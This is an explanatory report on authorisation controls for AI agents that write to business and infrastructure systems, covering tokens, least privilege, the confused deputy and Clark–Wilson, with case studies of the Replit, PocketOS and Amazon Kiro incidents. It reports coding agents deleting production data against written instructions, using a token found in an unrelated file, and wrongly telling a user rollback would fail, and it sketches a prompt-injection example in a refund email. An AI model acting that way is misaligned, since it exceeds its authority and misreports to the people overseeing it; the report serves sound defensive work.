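# Authorisation controls for automated actions that write to business and infrastructure systems

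## How controls on automated writes differ from controls on a chat assistant

Authorisation controls are the rules and mechanisms that determine what software may change in another system, such as a customer record, a bank balance or a running server. Researchers and computing companies developed most of the basic ideas in the 1970s and 1980s, for people at terminals and programs that did the same thing every time. Businesses now leave such changes to unattended workflows and, increasingly, to programs in which a language model chooses the next step.

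An automated write is a change that software makes to another system without a person performing it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available tools for programs built on language models and used download counts to estimate how much some of them are used. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A download does not prove that anyone ran the tool, and most of these tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files. Tools for moving money are a smaller but fast-growing group.

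### One refund, handled two ways

A customer asks an online shop for a $480 refund on a faulty dishwasher. A clerk uses a chat assistant, which looks up the order, finds it within the return period and drafts a reply. The clerk corrects a sentence, sends the reply and issues the refund from the payments screen under the clerk's own login, so the assistant changes nothing outside its own window.

In the second shop, the customer's email starts a workflow that runs without anyone at the shop reading the email. The workflow looks up the order, updates the customer record to show a refund, submits a $480 refund to the payment provider and closes the ticket. The last three steps are automated writes, each to a different system.

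Either program may be an agent, meaning a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and with what arguments. According to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the practical difference between an agent and a chatbot is that an agent works in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts. The clerk's assistant is a conversational agent, which serves one person in one session, and that person can see its output and react. The second shop's workflow runs on an orchestration platform, software that runs multi-step workflows across several systems and usually stores the credentials for them. Some workflows are fixed scripts with no model, and they can also send a wrong payment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a difficulty that a model adds. A reviewer can read the possible sequence of calls in ordinary software's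 code before it runs, but an agent composes the sequence as it runs, from text that mixes its instructions with whatever it has just read.

The shop has three kinds of control over either program. Permissions set what the software may do. For example, they might let it issue refunds up to $500 but never change a customer's bank details. An approval gate holds an action until a person or another system allows it. The shop might require a supervisor to approve every refund above $200. An audit trail records who requested, approved and executed an action, and what it changed.

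None of these controls replaces the others. The permission allows a $480 refund even if it goes to the wrong customer. The approval gate stops that refund only if the supervisor checks the name and the workflow has no other route to the payment provider. The audit trail doesn't prevent the mistake, but without it the shop may not learn of it until the right customer complains.

### Tokens and scopes

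Every request uses the authority of a person, service or agent, called the principal. Software usually proves that authority with a token, a digital credential that lets whoever holds it make requests to a system. The token's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits.

OAuth 2.0 is the common standard for issuing such tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a person who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, she would have to give the service her password, and it could then access her whole account until she changed the password. With OAuth, she logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request, and the server issues the printing service a token with a limited scope and lifetime. The standard also has a mode called client credentials, in which a program obtains a token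 for itself without a user approving the request at the time. The clerk's assistant would normally look up the order with a delegated token, like the printing service's, while the refund workflow would normally use client credentials.

Scopes are coarse permissions. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that a scope such as "email.send" does not specify the recipient, the content or the task that required the email. A similar payment scope would allow a $480 payment to any customer. An OAuth extension lets a program request authority for one specified transaction. Surapani and colleagues think this only partly solves the problem, because something still has to turn "sort out this complaint" into a list of permitted transactions.

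### Five points of comparison

| | Assistant drafting for a clerk | Workflow issuing the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Identity behind the payment | The clerk's | The workflow's own |
| Person present | The clerk, before anything goes out | Nobody, unless a developer builds a gate |
| Steps from one request | One draft | Three writes, plus any retries |
| Undoing it | Discard the draft | Easy for the ticket, hard for the money |
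| Reconstructing it | Ask the clerk; read the chat | Join up the logs of several systems |

Microsoft's documentation for Entra, its identity management service, distinguishes kinds of agent by the identity they use. Assistive agents work for a signed-in user, often through a chat window, with permissions that the user delegates. Autonomous agents run in the background under their own identity. If a clerk may refund only $100, an assistant with properly delegated authority cannot send the $480 refund either. An autonomous workflow's own account has to cover every refund the workflow will ever handle, so it has far more authority than any given ticket needs. According to Microsoft's security guidance of July 2026, teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's or some mix of the two, and they face the question again during an incident, when they need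 to know who was accountable and which approvals the action required.

The clerk's presence is itself a control, but an unreliable one, because people pay less attention when they must answer many approval requests, a problem called approval fatigue. An unattended workflow lacks even that control. *Authorization you build*, a 2026 UT Austin lecture, explains that a scheduled job has nobody to ask, and an approval step exists only where a developer has written one. Developers who work with coding assistants may expect a prompt before anything risky, but that prompt is part of the interactive tool.

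Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' programs made through the company's public API. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where a reader might want more supervision. Claude classified the calls from the context it could see around each one, so it would have missed any review that happened later in the process.

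A single request can also turn into several writes that each pass their own check but together exceed what was authorised. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorised to buy one item that delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limit, and the user ends up with two items. Retries can cause the same problem. If the payment provider sends the $480 but its confirmation is lost, the workflow may time out and send the instruction again, and the customer receives $960. The standard remedy is to use the same identifier for every attempt, so that the provider can recognise the repeat. A well-written script does this, but an agent may react to the timeout by changing its plan, for instance by splitting the refund into two payments of $240. The provider then treats these as new requests and pays both.

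A ticket can be reopened with a click, and a customer record can be restored from an old copy, but recovering a $480 refund may require the customer's cooperation. UT Austin classifies actions by consequence and reversibility and sets a default control for each class. Reading and local edits go ahead automatically. For emails, grades and software deployments, a person must approve the exact action. Deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure with stricter logging. Under this scheme, the refund would need at least one person's approval.

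Anthropic put irreversible actions at 0.8% of the calls in its sample, or about 8,000 calls, counting an email to a customer as irreversible. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where a bad edit is usually easy to revert, so a refund desk would probably have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

When an auditor later asks why the shop paid, the first shop has a clerk who can answer. The second has a payment log with the workflow's name in it, a ticket log and a customer database, and perhaps nothing that ties an entry in one to an entry in another. Microsoft lists what the logs need to capture:

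- the agent's identity, the role it used and the scope in force
- the resource and the action
- the user on whose behalf it acted, if there was one
- the time, and an identifier that runs from the workflow through the tool call to the receiving system

A team that keeps only the model's replies has an audit trail that looks complete but is, in Microsoft's words, "useless for forensics". UT Austin similarly says that an agent's own report of its actions is not evidence, and that somebody has to check the record against the systems themselves.

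### Where the contrast blurs

All of this assumes an assistant that only drafts. If it has a refund tool, the clerk can type "sort this out" and trigger the same three writes as the workflow, under the clerk's name. The clerk is present but may see the payment only after it has gone through, whereas a workflow that stops for a supervisor involves a person before the payment is made. The controls therefore have to apply to the write itself, whatever interface triggers it.

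Agents also tend to acquire write access gradually. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because its first use only requires reading. When the job grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds, the team grants wider access than it intended. Separate grants can add up in a similar way. Access to email, files, tickets and a code repository may look harmless when each integration is considered alone, but the combination permits actions that nobody considered.

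Chat assistants and automated workflows are both vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text it reads as instructions. For example, a customer's email might end with a line telling the agent to refund the last ten orders to a different card. If the assistant can only write drafts, a clerk would still have to issue the refunds. If it has a refund tool with no authorisation gate, it could issue them itself, as the workflow could.

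### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Current designs for agents lean heavily on Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It sets out eight design principles, of which least privilege and complete mediation recur most in work on agents. Least privilege means giving a principal only the permissions that its task needs, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Under complete mediation, the system checks that every access to every object is authorised. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Suppose a supervisor approves the $480 on Friday and the shop's fraud team freezes the account on Saturday. If the workflow pays on Monday without checking again, it will pay a frozen account.

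Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and agents make two of them, least privilege and complete mediation, harder to apply. Least privilege assumes that somebody knows what the task needs. Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent chooses among plans that need different access, such as looking up one order by its number or downloading the whole order table and searching it. Even if an administrator grants only the permissions the second plan needs, the agent still gets the whole table. Complete mediation is harder because one call may cause effects in other services that never pass through the component doing the checks.

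*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that sets a separate authority requirement for each field of a proposed action (the recipient, the operation and the content) and never infers authority from text alone. Under this design, a customer's email could supply the complaint but could not choose the card that receives a refund. A policy engine, which is a component outside the model, enforces these requirements by allowing or refusing each action according to fixed rules.

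Least privilege alone does not help when a program needs wide authority for its own job but also takes instructions from someone else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true story" from the timesharing company Tymshare. The company kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory and gave it permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

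Hardy found that the obvious fixes were inadequate. The compiler could not reject every file name in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output there. Rejecting the billing file by name would not have been enough, because there were other sensitive files and the company might add more. The problem was that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not specify which to use. Tymshare added a system call to switch between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority.

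A program in this position is a confused deputy, which uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The refund workflow can become one because its account can refund any order. If a customer's email quotes a stranger's order number, the workflow may issue a refund that the customer had no right to request. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorises its holder to act on it. The shop's order system could check that the customer owns the order, then give the workflow a credential that only permits refunding that order, up to $480, to the original card. The workflow could not use that credential to refund a stranger's order. Surapani and colleagues interpret prompt injection the same way, as untrusted content exploiting the authority of the user whom the agent serves.

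### The Clark–Wilson model applied to the refund

In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper arguing that security research had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected the commercial need to keep data correct. The paper attracted enough interest for a workshop that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

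Separation of duties is the rule that no single principal can both prepare and approve a sensitive action. A well-formed transaction is a procedure that takes the data from one valid state to another and leaves no other way to change it. In the Clark–Wilson model, users never edit protected data directly. They run certified procedures, and the system keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a procedure and the data that the procedure may touch for that user. It refuses any combination that is not on the list. For the refund, the list might look like this:

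| Principal | Procedure | Data it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Refund workflow | Prepare refund | Refund request |
| Supervisor | Approve refund | Refund request |
| Payment service | Pay refund | Payment ledger, customer record, ticket |

The customer's email counts as unprotected data, since anyone can write anything in it. The model requires any procedure that accepts such data to either turn it into valid data or reject it, for every possible input. "Prepare refund" must therefore check that the order exists, that it belongs to this customer and that $480 does not exceed what the customer paid. A language model that reads free text cannot guarantee this for every input. It can propose an order number and an amount, but ordinary code must check them.

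"Pay refund" can run only after the supervisor's approval changes the status of the request. In the original workflow, the customer record changed before the money moved, so a failed payment would have left a customer marked as refunded who had not received the money, which Clark and Wilson would call an invalid state. "Pay refund" must complete all three changes or reverse any it has made. If the provider doesn't respond, it must find out whether the payment went through before doing either. The model also requires separate procedures to verify the data. Here, one could compare the refunds in the customer records with the provider's statement every night.

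Under the model, every procedure must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. This addresses a problem noted by Saltzer and Schroeder, that a clever attacker can undo the records of a break-in. Anyone who certifies a procedure, or edits the list of who may run it, is also barred from running that procedure. For example, an administrator who can add a name to the "approve refund" list cannot approve refunds.

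The list of triples cannot express a rule that depends on a transaction's history. For example, a supervisor may reasonably stand in for a clerk and prepare a voucher, but must not then approve the same voucher. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) addresses this by tying the rule to the steps of each transaction, a mechanism modelled on paper forms that collect signatures as they travel. The list also fails to separate duties in software when the workflow and the approving service use the same stored credential. They appear on the list as two principals, but whoever obtains that credential can do both jobs.

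The second person is there partly because the computer cannot directly check what happens in the physical world. Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duties to keep data consistent with the things it describes, and nothing in the workflow confirms that the dishwasher was returned. A supervisor who checks the warehouse receipt therefore adds much more to the process than one who rereads the workflow's summary.

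The shop may still execute something other than what the supervisor approved. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol proposal that builds on the Clark–Wilson ideas, calls this the "what you see is what you sign" problem. European payment rules already require the authentication code for a payment to match a specific amount and payee. *Provable Authority* extends the match to every material field of the transaction and maintains it through execution and in the records kept afterwards. UT Austin teaches a simpler version, in which the approval contains a digest (a short code computed from the exact request), the approver's identity, a fifteen-minute expiry time and a single-use number. If the amount or the card changes after the supervisor has reviewed the request, the digest no longer matches, and "pay refund" stops and prepares a new request. It also stops if no supervisor is available.

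## The deleted production databases at Replit and PocketOS

Coding agents deleted two companies' production databases, the live copies of their records, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Both agents had been instructed in writing not to make destructive changes, but their credentials still allowed them to.

### Replit's code freeze

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out the agent on Replit, a platform where people build applications by describing them. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted his live database during a "code and action freeze". The freeze was only an instruction, which Tom's Hardware quotes as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and the agent could still write to the database while it was in force.

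Fortune reported that the lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent wrongly told him that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's answer if he had known then what he had since learned.

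Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Unlike the freeze, the separation and the planning mode limit what the agent can change.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

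PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the company's data loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he published the day after it happened.

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

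To do that the agent needed a token, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom web domains from the command line. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway's API. The request called the volumeDelete operation with the volume's identifier, and the production volume was gone nine seconds later.

The agent later generated a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence, but other details make such a mistake plausible. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and production. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in one environment. The agent's request specified a volume but no environment, so nothing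 in it limited the deletion to staging.

The next morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe kept billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

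### Railway's four levels of access

Railway offers three kinds of API token, plus OAuth.

| Level | What it reaches | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Personal scripts |
| Workspace token | One workspace | A team's shared automation |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Deploying a particular service |
| OAuth | The workspaces or projects the user selects | Outside applications |

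The agent had found an account token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab concedes that the company's token-creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest route gave more access than the job required. According to Railway's *Public API*, a user gets an account token by selecting "No workspace". Someone in a hurry could easily think this option gives the least access, when it gives the most.

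Railway's three kinds of API token limit where a token works but not which operations it can perform, so any token that can manage domains can also delete volumes. Crane was right to criticise this, but his complaint that every token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything, overstates the problem because a project token works in only one environment. A project token for staging would have prevented the agent from deleting the production volume, although a token for production, where a live service's domains would normally be, probably would not have.

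Other customers had noticed the same limitation. On Railway's forum, mariocodesforfun asked whether the API offered read-only access and was told that tokens inherit the user's own access. Another customer in the thread wanted a read-only token for working with AI agents. OAuth comes closer to this, as Railway's instructions for agents list viewer, member and admin access levels for it, with access tokens that expire after an hour.

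### Why only the dashboard had a delay

Railway had already built a remedy for accidental deletion. In August 2025, Railway (2025) announced a way to recover deleted volumes. The method is soft deletion, in which the system marks something as deleted but keeps the data for a while. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, described how it worked for someone using the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services:

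1. The server checks that the user has access to the environment. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication if the account has it.
2. A workflow records a deletion date 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
3. The workflow waits until somebody cancels or the 48 hours run out.
4. If somebody cancels, the workflow clears the date and restores the volume to its environment.
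5. Otherwise a second workflow detaches the volume from its services and destroys the data on disk.

The function that started the workflow deleted the volume immediately unless the caller requested a delay and supplied both a user and a record of the proposed change. API calls to volumeDelete also deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab explains that the API had always run an operation as soon as the caller authenticated, and that customers' deployment scripts relied on this. He says the agent skipped the existing safeguards by using a "legacy endpoint".

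Railway's documentation warned that the operation was permanent, and the company had recently seen a similar case. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had two volumes attached to the same place and a database that would not start. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), the customer describes trying to fix the conflict with volumeDelete and removing the volume that held the production data. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the dashboard.

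### The missing backups and the recovery

Crane believed that PocketOS's recent backups had been deleted with the volume, because Railway stored them in the same place. Railway's documentation supported this belief, stating that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says instead that the API call triggered a cascading delete, in which removing one record automatically removes the records that depend on it, and that this made the volume's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

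More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS recovered all of it but does not specify which copy Railway used. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the incident under 27 April, three days after the deletion. Although the data had survived, PocketOS had a weekend of disruption because nobody there could see or reach the surviving copy.

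Railway changed the API so that it also keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Railway (2026) announced this on 1 May as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the token choices clearer. It now instructs agents to choose the narrowest token that is sufficient for the task.

According to a reply in May to *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), which reported the accidental replacement of a production volume, the 48-hour period applies to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones, which still exist but have had their contents erased. The soft-deletion code that Abdelwahab published also accepts a signal that overrides the wait and deletes the volume at once. The delay therefore protects data from an agent only if the agent's token cannot send that signal.

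### The dispute over responsibility

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop an agent from destroying production systems, and Crane had added his own safety rules to the project. He considers Railway's failures arguably worse, because they were built into the platform and affected every customer with production data on it. He left the model's share of the responsibility for a later post. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion when it reported the recovery.

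Railway accepted some of the criticism and changed its API. But Abdelwahab stresses that the request carried a valid token and that the API treated it like a request from any script. He attributes the deletion to the agent's interpretation of its task, which can drift from what the user wanted.

Others blamed the customer. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked what Railway would do about the problem, and someone replied that people should be fine as long as they don't keep a production key "in a random file". PocketOS had indeed left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and the newest backup it could restore without Railway's help was three months old.

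PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent, but Crane's explanation that he didn't know how much the token could do is credible, given Railway's own description of its token-creation process. Railway has less excuse for the API's lack of a delay before deletion. Only Railway could make the API's deletions reversible, it had already built a way to do so, and a customer had reported the same kind of accident less than two weeks earlier.

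The case against Cursor depends on what its safety rules could be expected to prevent. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" (git is a program that tracks versions of code). The agent deleted the volume through a request to a hosting company, which is not a git command, so it could have done this without breaking that rule.

A broader rule might not have worked either. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message but then ran more commands. According to Crane, a Cursor team member attributed this to a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan.

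Lemkin's freeze and Crane's safety rules were only text, which a model can misread or disregard. Crane wrote after the deletion that system prompts, the standing instructions a vendor gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". Enforced permissions block an unauthorised request whatever the model has concluded. Replit could have enforced Lemkin's freeze by withdrawing the agent's write access to the live database until he lifted it.

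### Typed confirmation or a delay

Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His suggestions include typing the volume's name and approving the action by text message or email.

Typed confirmation suits a website better than an API, because scripts call an API with nobody at the keyboard and would stall at a prompt. If the API instead required the volume's name as an extra field in the request, an agent could fill it in as easily as a script could. Approval by text message would require a person's decision, but every routine deletion, including those in overnight jobs, would have to wait for it.

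Delaying a deletion doesn't require anyone to confirm it. The script gets its response immediately and continues, while the data stays on disk for two days in case anyone objects. However, the provider has to store the data for longer, and somebody has to notice the deletion in time. PocketOS would have met that deadline, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But if the deleted data were an archive that people open twice a year, they could easily fail to notice within 48 hours, which is why the email to administrators matters.

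### Which controls would have prevented the loss

| Control | What PocketOS had | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower token | An account token in a readable file | Prevention, if limited to staging or to domain changes |
| Separate environments | Staging and production, with one token that reached both | Prevention, if each had its own credentials |
| Approval | Written rules, but no gate that held the request | Prevention, if the approver saw that the volume was in production |
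| Delayed deletion | Available in the dashboard only | Limitation to a short outage |
| Separate backups | A copy three months old | Limitation to changes since the last copy |

The condition attached to approval is demanding. The request identified the volume by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", and someone who believed the agent was tidying up staging might well have approved it. A useful approval screen would have to name the environment and the service using the volume. Crane's presence did not make up for the lack of an approval step. He told Aquino that he watched the incident unfold from his computer, but he realised something was wrong only when texts about failing systems began to arrive.

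Delayed deletion would probably not have kept PocketOS online. Cancelling a deletion restores the volume to its environment, which suggests the volume leaves the environment as soon as the delay begins. But the delay would have let Crane undo the deletion within minutes, without waiting for Railway to search for a copy.

How much a separate backup limits the loss depends on its age and who can delete it. A daily copy would have reduced the gap from three months to a day at most. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that only exported copies kept elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project, and it explains how to schedule them. Its example puts the copies in a storage bucket in the same Railway project, although the guide also mentions storage outside Railway. Since an account token can reach everything in the account, outside storage is safer, provided its password isn't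 in another file the agent can read.

At Replit, separate databases with separate credentials would have prevented the deletion. The existing rollback feature limited the damage, but only after Lemkin stopped relying on the agent's statement that it would not work.

### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

It is hard to tell how common such losses are. In May 2026 the data security company Cyera published *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), an attempt to collect reports of them. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public records dating from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, AI safety research, the security press and online forums. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and group them, and their research team reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including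 188 in which an autonomous system caused harm without an outside attacker.

The most common type of damage was deletion of data or code, with 65 cases, most involving coding agents that ran without confirmation gates. The collection also includes an Amazon outage linked to its Kiro coding agent. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to the spread of coding agents. Growing press attention could also explain some of the rise. The collection does not record how many agents ran without incident, so it cannot be used to calculate an incident rate. Halamish and Tokarev think the true number of cases is much higher, because companies have reasons to keep such failures private.

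Cyera has a commercial interest in the problem. It sells data loss prevention software, and it recommends in the report that companies apply their existing data loss prevention policies to agents. Two months later, Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) was part of a series promoting the launch of Agent Guardian, its product for controlling agents.

The report also has errors and gaps that make its totals unreliable. Its three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Some cases rest on one user's complaint on the code-hosting site GitHub, such as one that Claude Code moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between the user's own wallets without permission. The PocketOS entry describes some of the company's data as permanently lost, although the report came out a month after Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data.

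## Amazon's Kiro outage and the argument over peer review

In mid-December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows what they spend on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the outage, but Amazon blamed an engineer's permissions.

### Two accounts of the outage

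The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports what four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper. Engineers let Kiro make some changes, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, so the tools had the same permissions as that person. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

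Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The error was in a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a session. Amazon called the event extremely limited. It affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem.

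The two accounts agree on more than the tone of the rebuttal suggests. In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not address the reported deletion or the 13 hours. It also concedes that the AI tool was involved by describing that involvement as a coincidence. In both accounts, an engineer had more access than the job should have allowed.

The accounts conflict more directly over a second event. Several employees told the Financial Times about another outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an older Amazon coding assistant. A senior AWS employee described the two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon, so the company accepted that it had happened but denied that it had affected AWS.

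### An agent with its operator's permissions

Suppose a company normally requires a second person to approve changes to production, but an engineer's role allows direct changes, perhaps for emergencies or because somebody set it up wrongly. An agent that the engineer starts under that role can also change production without a second person's approval, because AWS checks the role's permissions when a request arrives, and a deletion sent by the agent passes the same check as one the engineer types.

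Amazon is right that the same role would have let a person delete the environment by hand. But when a company exempts an experienced engineer from review, it relies on that engineer's judgement about when to use the exemption. If an agent shares the engineer's role, the exemption also covers the agent's choices, which the engineer may not see until afterwards.

Kiro's default prompt asks for confirmation from the person running the agent. The agent is using that same person's permissions, so the prompt doesn't provide separation of duties or replace the missing peer review. Amazon has not explained whether the engineer in December approved the deletion at a prompt or had configured Kiro to proceed without one. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention" suggests the second, but it is one anonymous person's description of two incidents.

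### A ceiling on the agent's role

The alternative is to give the agent a separate role that can never do more than the engineer and also has a fixed upper limit. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes a way to set that limit in IAM, the AWS service that manages identities and permissions. A permissions boundary is a policy that sets the most a user or role can do, but grants nothing by itself. If the role's ordinary policy allows a set of actions E and the boundary allows a set C, the role can perform only the actions in both sets, E ∩ C, minus any that either policy explicitly denies.

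For the reporting service, an administrator could create an agent role, attach the engineer's policy to it, and add a boundary that allows the agent to read anything but delete only test environments:

| Action | Engineer's policy (E) | Agent's boundary (C) | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read production logs | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Delete the test environment | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
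| Delete the production environment | Allows | Does not allow | Refused |
| Read payroll files | Does not allow | Allows | Refused |

An agent running under the engineer's own role could carry out the third action, but AWS blocks it under the separate role. The fourth row shows why the boundary can be fairly general. The boundary allows all reads, but the agent still can't open the payroll files because the engineer can't.

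A session policy has a similar effect without a second role. The engineer's software starts a temporary session under the engineer's role and passes in an extra policy, and the session gets only the permissions that both the role and the policy allow. Changes to the engineer's permissions carry over automatically, but if somebody forgets to pass in the policy, the session gets everything the role allows.

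AWS's documentation also shows how a boundary can fail. A role that can edit permissions might remove its own boundary, or create a user with more access than the role itself has. In AWS's example, an administrator named María lets a colleague, Zhang, create users, but only with a boundary she has written. When Zhang forgets to attach it, AWS refuses to create the user. María also blocks him from deleting boundaries or editing the policies that define them. An agent that maintains a reporting service doesn't need to manage users or permissions, so its boundary can deny all such changes.

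A less obvious gap involves resources with their own access policies, such as storage buckets. If a bucket's policy grants access directly to the agent's session, AWS allows that access even when the boundary doesn't include it, unless a policy explicitly denies it. For the production environment, an administrator should therefore explicitly deny deletion in the boundary rather than just leave it off the list of allowed actions.

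The policy also depends on the administrator having a reliable way to tell production from test resources, which PocketOS's volume names did not provide. The agent must also be unable to access the engineer's own credentials, because it could use them to make the request that AWS refused under the agent's role.

Amazon's Kiro team has since described an agent that investigates alarms using read-only access to AWS accounts (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*). After one alarm at 2:33 a.m., the agent posted a diagnosis in 13 minutes and 35 seconds, and the engineer on call decided what to do. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the team can gate the rest. The post promotes Amazon's own product, but the division of labour is sensible. Limiting the agent's access hinders it little in this job because diagnosis consists mostly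 of reading. An agent that has to repair the fault would reach the limits of its permissions much sooner.

### Peer review for production access

After the December outage, AWS introduced staff training and what Amazon calls "mandatory peer review for production access". The Decoder thinks the timing casts doubt on Amazon's explanation of user error. That inference is weak, because companies use peer review to catch user errors. The new rule does suggest that, before December, one person could set up a role incorrectly and expose a production system without anyone else checking.

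Amazon's phrase could describe two controls. A colleague might check that a production role's permissions are appropriate before an engineer receives it, which could have caught the misconfigured role. Or a colleague might review each change made with that access, which could have caught the deletion. The Financial Times's report that the engineers made changes without the usual second approval suggests the second meaning, but Amazon's statement is consistent with either.

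The difference between reviewing access and reviewing an action is greater with an agent than with a person. A colleague who approves an engineer's request for an hour of production access "to fix the cost reports" can ask what the engineer intends to do. If the engineer then passes the job to an agent, the agent may choose to delete the environment halfway through that hour, after the review is over. A review can catch that only if it applies to the deletion itself.

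### The retail outages of March 2026

A few weeks after the dispute over Kiro, Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* that an internal document prepared for a meeting about them listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

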